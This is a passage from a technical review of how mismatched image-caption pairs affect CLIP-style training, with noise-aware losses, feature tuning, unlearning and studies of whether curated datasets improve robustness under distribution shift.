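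The copy helps more when the model has started to memorise the error. Suppose the model now gives the plant caption a share of 0.5, while the copy still gives it 0.018. The ordinary loss then pulls the caption towards the image with a slope of −10, and the combined loss with a slope of about −2.

ALBEF trained on 14 million images. BLIP takes its soft labels, which reduce false negatives, from this method.

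### Estimating which pairs are noise

ALBEF gives the recorded caption the same weight in every pair. *NLIP* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2022) reduces the weight only for pairs that look mismatched. Networks tend to learn easy, correct examples first, so after five passes through the data, mismatched pairs should still have a high loss. *NLIP* fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and computes the probability, *ε*, that a pair belongs to the high-loss group.

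Suppose the curves for clean and noisy pairs are centred on losses of 2 and 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of pairs are noisy. A pair with a loss of 5 has a 93% chance of being noisy, and one with a loss of 3 has about a 0.5% chance.

NLIP sets a smoothing rate *w* = 0.5*ε* for each pair and changes the loss to

$$-\ln\frac{(1-w_i)\,e^{s_{ii}}}{(1-w_i)\,e^{s_{ii}} + \frac{w_i}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

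where *s* is similarity and *B* is the batch size. As printed, this can't be right. For a pair that is certainly clean, *w* is zero, the fraction equals 1 and the loss is zero, so the model would learn nothing from its best pairs. Huang and colleagues describe the method as based on label smoothing, which would instead give

$$-(1-w_i)\ln p_{ii} - \frac{w_i}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\ln p_{ij}$$

This version does what they describe. It leaves the loss unchanged for a clean pair and moves part of the target to the other captions for a suspect one. With *ε* = 0.93, the slope on the plant caption shrinks from −19.6 to about −10. Because *w* never exceeds 0.5, the recorded caption keeps at least half of the target, even when it is certainly wrong.

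As with filtering by CLIP score, the method can also penalise correct captions that are merely rare or difficult.

NLIP also replaces suspect captions with generated ones, using nouns suggested by an outside model. Trained on 26 million Flickr photos, it reached 47.4% on ImageNet, compared with 39.2% for CLIP. Very little of this gain came from handling noise, since accuracy was already 46.7% with neither the changed loss nor the new captions. The changed loss alone raised it to 47.0%. When a CLIP model trained on the same photos suggested the nouns, the full method reached only 43.0%. The new captions mattered more for retrieval, where they raised accuracy at finding the right caption from 72.2% to 82.6%. The changed loss had added 1.2 points.

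Tao, Wang and colleagues (*NEVLP*, 2024) give the same formula and report larger effects. They connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model and trained the connecting part on 42 million images. Removing the noise-dependent loss lowered Flickr retrieval by 4.0 points for captions and 5.1 for images. They tested retrieval, captioning and question answering. Huang and colleagues' main tests also cover classification, but not on the shifted versions of ImageNet. Neither result shows that the changed loss improves robustness to such shifts.

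### Reshaping a finished model's features

Most people who use a large model can't retrain it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, designed NMTune for them, after finding that noise flattens the singular values of a model's features. The method freezes the model and trains a small network to turn its features, *F*, into new ones, *Z*, for a particular task. Three penalties, or regularisers, shape the new features:

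- **Consistency** keeps *Z* close to *F*, so that the small network doesn't erase what the model knows. It is the squared distance between the two after scaling.
- **Covariance** discourages different features from carrying the same information. It adds up the squared covariances between them.
- **Dominant singular value** strengthens the main direction, which noise weakens. It is −σ₁/Σσᵢ, so the loss falls as the largest value's share grows.

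$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.01\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}})$$

The last two penalties may seem to conflict, but features can be uncorrelated even if one of them varies much more than the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested five public models on 14 in-domain and four out-of-domain tasks. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models. Two are CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, and the third, Swin-L, was trained on ImageNet-21K, a large labelled dataset. The table also includes a version with the small network but no penalties.

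| Model | Tests | Linear probe (%) | Small network only (%) | NMTune (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | In-domain | 88.9 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | Out-of-domain | 66.9 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | In-domain | 86.9 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | Out-of-domain | 66.9 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Swin-L, labels | In-domain | 81.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| Swin-L, labels | Out-of-domain | 50.9 | 51.2 | 52.4 |

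Across all five models, NMTune beat linear probes by 0.6 to 2.3 points in-domain and 1.5 to 3.6 out-of-domain. The small network accounts for part of this gain. The penalties added 0.8 to 1.7 points in-domain and 0.7 to 1.9 out-of-domain compared with that network alone.

These gains don't prove that NMTune repairs damage from noise, because nobody knows how accurate these models would have been if pre-trained on clean data. The models with known amounts of added noise give better evidence. NMTune narrowed the out-of-domain gap between models with no added noise and those with 5% added noise, but it also improved the models with no added noise. It is probably a generally useful tuning method that offsets some of the harm from noise as a side effect.

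### Unlearning mismatched pairs

Han and colleagues' method, NCU, fine-tunes a trained CLIP model to undo what it learned from mismatched images and captions. Unlike CleanCLIP, a defence against deliberately planted pairs, NCU doesn't need a separate clean dataset.

In each batch, NCU marks the image-text pairs that the model matches least well as probable mismatches. It then learns an opposite for each caption, roughly equivalent to "this is not a potted plant", that lies far from the caption's own image but closer to unrelated images. NCU does this because only pushing the mismatched images and texts apart would leave the direction unspecified and could damage other knowledge.

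The method then calculates how to divide each image's matching weight among the captions in the batch. It treats this as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move weight from one set to another with the smallest total penalty, where more similar items have a smaller penalty. If a pair is a suspected mismatch, the recorded caption gets no weight and the other captions in the batch become the targets. For other pairs, the recorded caption stays the main target, but similar captions get partial credit, which reduces false negatives. Finally, it tunes both encoders to fit these weights.

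| Training pairs | Image encoder | ImageNet before (%) | ImageNet after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | ViT-B/16 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Conceptual 12M, 12 million | ViT-B/16 | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| Recaptioned Flickr photos, 15 million | ViT-B/32 | 17.8 | 21.9 |

For the model in the first row, forgetting suspected mismatches alone gave 19.2%, correcting false negatives alone gave 17.7%, and simply pushing suspected mismatches apart gave 16.7%. Linear probes improved by less than two points on every dataset tested, so NCU seems to repair the link between images and words more than it repairs the image features.

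The method took ten extra passes through the data, and the main comparisons don't include a model given the same extra passes of ordinary training. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer training. Han and colleagues call the result "more robust", but their main tests cover ordinary classification and retrieval and don't include the shifted versions of ImageNet.

### Comparing cost, access and evidence

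| Method | Extra cost | What the user needs | Largest test | Evidence under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New captions | Captioning every image, then training | The images, a captioner and a full training run | About a billion images | Small gain in Nguyen and colleagues' test, large gain in *TuringViT* |
| Noise-dependent loss | Estimating noise during training | Control over the training run | 42 million images | No shifted ImageNet results in the main tests |
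| NMTune | A few GPU-hours for each group of tasks | The model's features and labelled examples | Models trained on two billion pairs | 0.7 to 1.9 points over the small network alone |
| Unlearning | Ten passes of tuning | The model's weights and some training pairs | 15 million pairs | No shifted ImageNet results in the main tests |

Generating new captions takes a lot of compute, but the same captions can be used to train many models. Captioning the 1.28 billion images in DataComp's large pool with BLIP2 took 4,740 GPU-hours, about five times as many as one training run on that pool, but far fewer than the roughly 86,000 that OpenAI used for its best CLIP model.

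NMTune took 12.8 GPU-hours for its 18 image datasets, compared with 7.2 for linear probes. It works even when a company provides only features through an online service, but it can't help someone who uses CLIP zero-shot, because it needs labelled examples of each task. NCU can improve zero-shot use and worked with as few as 500,000 of the original 3 million pairs. Someone with the weights but no training data would have to try NCU on other web pairs, which Han and colleagues did not test.

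## Are models trained on curated data more robust in practice?

Most people who use a CLIP model download one that is already trained, so they need to know whether models trained on carefully selected data work better on unfamiliar images. This is hard to tell by comparing trained models, because they usually differ in size, design and length of training as well as in their data.

### Thirty-six models on altered images

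Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 public image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Only the tests were the same for all the models. For five of the six tests, the researchers shifted the colours of ImageNet photos, laid two kinds of see-through geometric pattern over them, pasted objects onto artificial backgrounds, and added damage such as blur and fog. The sixth test used ImageNet-R, which includes art and cartoons. They measured each model's failure rate, the share of images it classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

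The average failure rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets, and the correlation between the two in this sample was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both together:

$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

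After adjusting for parameter count, ten times as much data lowers the failure rate by less than half a point, compared with 3.2 points in the original fit. The fits imply that models with ten times the data had about 1.6 times as many parameters on average, and this difference in size accounts for roughly 2.7 of the 3.2 points.

Most of the CLIP models failed more often than the trend for data alone predicts. Zimmerli and colleagues write that this is "presumably" due to the lower quality of web pairs, but they didn't test this, and model size explains at least part of the difference. For a small CLIP model with 151 million parameters and two billion training pairs, the data trend predicts a failure rate of about 26%, and the joint formula predicts about 31%. The four larger CLIP models that they report in detail were also trained on web pairs, yet all four failed less often than the data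 trend predicts.

The largest version of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on 142 million selected images without text, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two large SigLIP models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. The joint formula predicts a failure rate of about 20% for a model of DINOv2's size, so something other than size helped it. The reason may be careful selection of images, but DINOv2 also uses a different training method and needs a classifier trained on labelled images, whereas the CLIP models worked zero-shot. Because DINOv2's training data have no captions, its lead is not evidence about the effect of mismatched captions.

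Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate trends for models trained on web-crawled data and for the rest. By these trends, the web group's failure rate is six to seven points higher at equal dataset size. However, the two groups' dataset sizes don't overlap, so this figure depends on extrapolating the trends.

Five of the six tests use artificial changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage on natural distribution shifts disappeared on ImageNet-C, the corrupted images that Zimmerli and colleagues used. A CLIP model can therefore have a mediocre average across the six tests and still do very well on sketches or new photographs.

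### Four CLIP models with different training data

Zimmerli and colleagues looked more closely at four CLIP models of the same size, ViT-L/14. The table gives their failure rates, averaged within each kind of test.

| Test | MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs (%) | MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs (%) | DFN-2B (%) | EVA02, LAION-2B and COYO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 10.3 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
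| Circle patterns | 53.3 | 46.8 | 50.4 | 37.8 |
| Other patterns | 37.2 | 35.3 | 37.9 | 29.7 |
| Artificial backgrounds | 23.3 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 28.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Overall | 27.1 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 18.5 |

The two MetaCLIP models are the easiest to compare because their developers selected the image-text pairs in the same way. The model trained on the larger dataset had a lower failure rate on every kind of test. The overall drop of 2.8 points is slightly more than Zimmerli and colleagues' own data trend predicts for about six times as many pairs, although they describe the benefit of scale without quality control as minimal.

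The model trained on DFN-2B, a dataset selected by a specially trained filter, did only slightly better overall than the model trained on the larger MetaCLIP dataset. The DFN model handled colour changes and corruptions better, but patterns that hide part of the object worse. Under the densest pattern of circles, it failed on 87.7% of images, compared with 77.3% for the MetaCLIP model. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed photos of partly hidden objects. That would be a drawback of strict filtering, but they didn't check whether such photos are rarer in DFN-2B.

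EVA02 did best by a wide margin, though its training data came mostly from LAION-2B, which is less strictly filtered than DFN-2B. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the mixture of sources and call the four architectures identical. But *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) points out that EVA02's developers began with models already trained on ImageNet. The comparison can't separate that advantage from the effect of the data.

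### Do curated data reduce reliance on backgrounds?

A model may recognise a shark partly by the water around it, and then fail when the shark appears somewhere else. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, built a test called COVAR to measure this. They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made further versions, for example by flipping, rotating, cropping or shrinking the object, which brought the total to 396,000 images.

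To find out why a model made an error, the researchers hid one region of the image at a time and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. If the regions that caused the largest drops were mainly in the background, they counted the error as background-driven.

They tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models. Four of these have the same size and image resolution but were trained on different data. The table adds their ordinary ImageNet accuracy, as reported by Nezhurina and colleagues.

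| Training data | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy with new backgrounds (%) | Average COVAR accuracy (%) | Errors due to background, new backgrounds (%) | Errors due to background, changed object size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-2B | 81.4 | 59.1 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| OpenAI's data | 75.5 | 56.5 | 47.2 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| LAION-2B | 75.2 | 59.7 | 49.8 | 16.9 | 35.5 |

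Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models trained on curated data, such as DataComp-1B, rely less on backgrounds, but the evidence is weak. With new backgrounds, the four models' shares of background-driven errors are within 1.4 percentage points of one another. When the object changes size, training on LAION-2B gives clearly worse results, but training on OpenAI's data works as well as training on DataComp-1B. The smallest DataComp model tested, a ViT-B/32, had the highest share of all 18 models under that change, at 50.7%. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which used a slightly lower resolution, had 38.2%.

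The DFN-2B model is six points more accurate than the LAION-2B model on ordinary ImageNet but slightly less accurate on COVAR. However, the LAION model trained for longer, on about 34 billion examples compared with about 13 billion for the others. Agarwal and colleagues also don't give each model's accuracy on the original photos of the 33 classes, so part of the reversal could come from the choice of classes.

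### A weakness that came partly from preprocessing

Differences in robustness that look like effects of the training data can come from how images are scaled before they enter the network. Software subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by a constant. CLIP models usually divide by about 0.27, while many classifiers trained on labels divide by 0.5. If Gaussian noise (random speckle) changes a pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network's input changes by about 0.37 when the divisor is 0.27 and by 0.2 when it is 0.5.

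Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that the smaller constants raise an upper limit on a network's sensitivity by a factor of up to 1.91. This alone doesn't establish harm, because dividing by smaller constants increases the image's contrast as well as the speckle. Their experiments are better evidence. They fine-tuned five CLIP models of the same design to recognise pet breeds or aircraft, once with the usual CLIP constants and once with the other set, and tested them on speckled images.

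| Pre-training data | Pets, CLIP constants (%) | Pets, other constants (%) | Aircraft, CLIP constants (%) | Aircraft, other constants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-2B | 73.3 | 79.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
| OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 | 49.1 | 66.0 |
| DataComp-1B | 67.3 | 78.4 | 52.7 | 66.3 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion pairs | 62.3 | 78.5 | 49.7 | 69.5 |
| LAION-2B | 54.0 | 75.6 | 38.5 | 55.0 |

In the pets test, the apparent advantage in speckle resistance of the model trained on DFN-2B over the one trained on LAION-2B depends heavily on the constants. It falls from 19.3 points with the usual constants to 4.2 when they are changed. On aircraft, most of the gap remains after the same change, at 15.7 points, but the DFN-2B model already leads by 12.8 points on clean photos, so its lead comes mainly from being better at classifying aircraft in general.

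Kim and colleagues call the constants the primary cause of CLIP's weakness to Gaussian noise, but this explanation fits some tasks better than others. With the larger constants, a similar network trained on ImageNet labels still scored 89.2% on noisy pet images, about ten points above the best CLIP model. On aircraft it scored only 53.6%, below all five CLIP models.

They also replaced single blocks of OpenAI's CLIP with blocks from a network trained on labels, to test whether the weakness lay in what CLIP had learned. The best replacement raised accuracy on speckled pet images from 58.4% to 60.8%. But a block from one network rarely works well in another, so this result is weak evidence against an effect of the training data.

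### Changing only the data in a vision-language model

Training new models under identical conditions avoids most of these problems. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, did this for chat-style vision-language models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). The company joined a SigLIP 2 image encoder to a small language model and trained two versions on 25 billion tokens each, with the same architecture, settings and compute. One version used about 10 million examples from an existing collection, MAmmoTH-VL, and the other used DatologyAI's curated version of that collection.

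The researchers tested models with two billion parameters on 20 public benchmarks. Eleven of these cover kinds of task that had guided the curation, and the average score on them rose from 55.1% to 70.5%. The average on the other nine, which had not guided the curation, rose from 52.2% to 59.4%, and scores improved on all nine.

Much of the larger gain came from four tests of grounding, which means locating the object that a phrase describes. The average on the remaining seven guided benchmarks rose by only 4.8 points, less than on the nine others. So the curation also helped with tasks it was not designed for. One of the nine, BLINK, requires comparing several images. Accuracy on it rose from 41.7% to 44.8%, although each training example contained only one image.

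DatologyAI also reports that curation made training more reliable. Across nine skills, the average standard deviation between repeated runs fell from 2.47 to 0.82 points. Most of that drop again comes from grounding, where the standard deviation fell from 14.2 to 1.7. For the other eight skills, the average fell from about 1.0 to 0.7.

The gains are large, but they don't measure the effect of bad web captions. MAmmoTH-VL consists of instruction data, meaning questions and tasks with answers, many of which other models had rewritten. DatologyAI removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mixture of subjects and added synthetic examples, some of them designed for particular skills. The reported comparisons test all these changes together, so nobody can tell how much the filtering contributed. The company calls the nine benchmarks "out-of-distribution" because it didn't use them to design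 the curation. Keeping them separate is a useful check against tuning the curation to the benchmarks, but it doesn't create a controlled shift from one kind of image to another.

### Open datasets at matched compute

For CLIP models, Nezhurina and colleagues compared three public datasets, DataComp-1B, Re-LAION and DFN-2B, each with 1.4 billion pairs that they could still download. They trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each run. They then fitted a curve to the lowest error reached with each amount of compute, *C*:

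$$\text{error}(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha} + E$$

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, α determines how fast the error falls, and *A* and *B* adjust the curve's height and its start. Comparing whole curves avoids relying on a result that holds at only one scale. For instance, CLIP performs better than MaMMUT, a model that also learns to write captions, when compute is small, but worse when compute is large.

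Models trained on DataComp-1B had lower ImageNet error than models trained on Re-LAION, but the two groups were about equally good at retrieving COCO images. Models trained on DFN-2B did better than both on both tasks. The DFN runs stopped at about 300 million examples, a tenth as many as in the longest runs on the other two datasets, so the claim that DFN-2B leads at full scale rests partly on other evidence. The datasets had the same number of pairs and the models used the same compute, so the comparison is good evidence that selection improves accuracy. But Nezhurina and colleagues fitted curves for shifted images only with models trained on DataComp-1B, so their results don't show which dataset produces the most robust models.

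*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) compares LAION-400M and DataComp-1B on both common and rare subjects, using the same training method and 2.56 billion examples, counting repeats, for each. The DataComp-1B model scored 72.6% on ImageNet, against 67.5% for the LAION-400M model, and 52.0% against 45.5% on Let It Wag!, a test of rare concepts. On the logit scale used for effective robustness, the two gains are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.26, so the better data helped about as much with rare subjects as with common ones. Some of the gain may come from size, however, because DataComp-1B is more than three times as large and repetition may have held the LAION-400M model back.

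### More accurate, but no more robust than expected

Whether curation raises effective robustness depends on how accurate we expect a more accurate model to be under shift. Feuer and colleagues found no single line that fits models trained on many different datasets, so the choice of baseline matters. The unfiltered pools in *DataComp* provide a suitable baseline. For the three larger pools, accuracy on the six shifted sets plotted against ImageNet accuracy on the logit scale falls close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.87.

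The next table gives the performance under shift predicted for models trained on filtered data, based on the line segments between those points. The predictions in the last three rows require extending the upper segment beyond 72.3%, the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the largest unfiltered pool.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | Predicted under shift (%) | Actual under shift (%) | Difference (points) |
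|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by CLIP score, 128 million pool | 27.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | +0.2 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, 1.28 billion pool | 57.8 | 47.7 | 47.4 | −0.3 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, 12.8 billion pool | 76.4 | 65.4 | 65.5 | +0.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2 | 68.5 | 67.9 | −0.6 |
| DFN-2B | 81.4 | 71.0 | 68.8 | −2.2 |

Filtering by CLIP score made the models better at everything, by about as much as a larger pool and a larger network would have. It did not change their effective robustness, because they stayed on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Models trained on DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, which were both filtered with the help of ImageNet's training images, fall below that line.

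Fang, Jose and colleagues tested that last point more directly. They tuned a filter on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photos, then trained models of the same size, for the same amount of training, on what it selected from the pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs. Tuning the filter raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% on ImageNet but only from 50.8% to 54.0% under shift. The shortfall against the same baseline grew from about 1.0 to 2.8 points. Earlier, training the filter on more, and more varied, examples had raised accuracy by 1.5 points under shift and only 0.4 on ImageNet. Better filtering can therefore improve effective robustness a little, but tuning the filter toward ImageNet can more than cancel that improvement.

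The 2026 comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the logit scale, DataComp's average lead over Re-LAION on three shifted sets was about 0.22, slightly less than the 0.25 the baseline predicts.

ViT-L/14 models trained on the larger MetaCLIP dataset and on DataComp-1B both score 79.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, the MetaCLIP model scores 72.6% and the DataComp model 72.1%. DataComp-1B's curation included a check that captions fit their images, which MetaCLIP's did not, but the check brought no visible advantage on this shift.

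DFN-2B is still a reasonable choice, because its model is the most accurate in the table on shifted images. Fang, Jose and colleagues say their models keep CLIP's favourable robustness. This is compatible with the shortfall, which is measured against other web-trained models. Compared with classifiers trained on ImageNet alone, OpenAI's first CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. For a user who expects photographs and drawings like those in the standard tests, the best choice is the model with the highest accuracy on those tests. Someone whose images show half-hidden objects or unusual settings has less reason to trust a lead on ImageNet.
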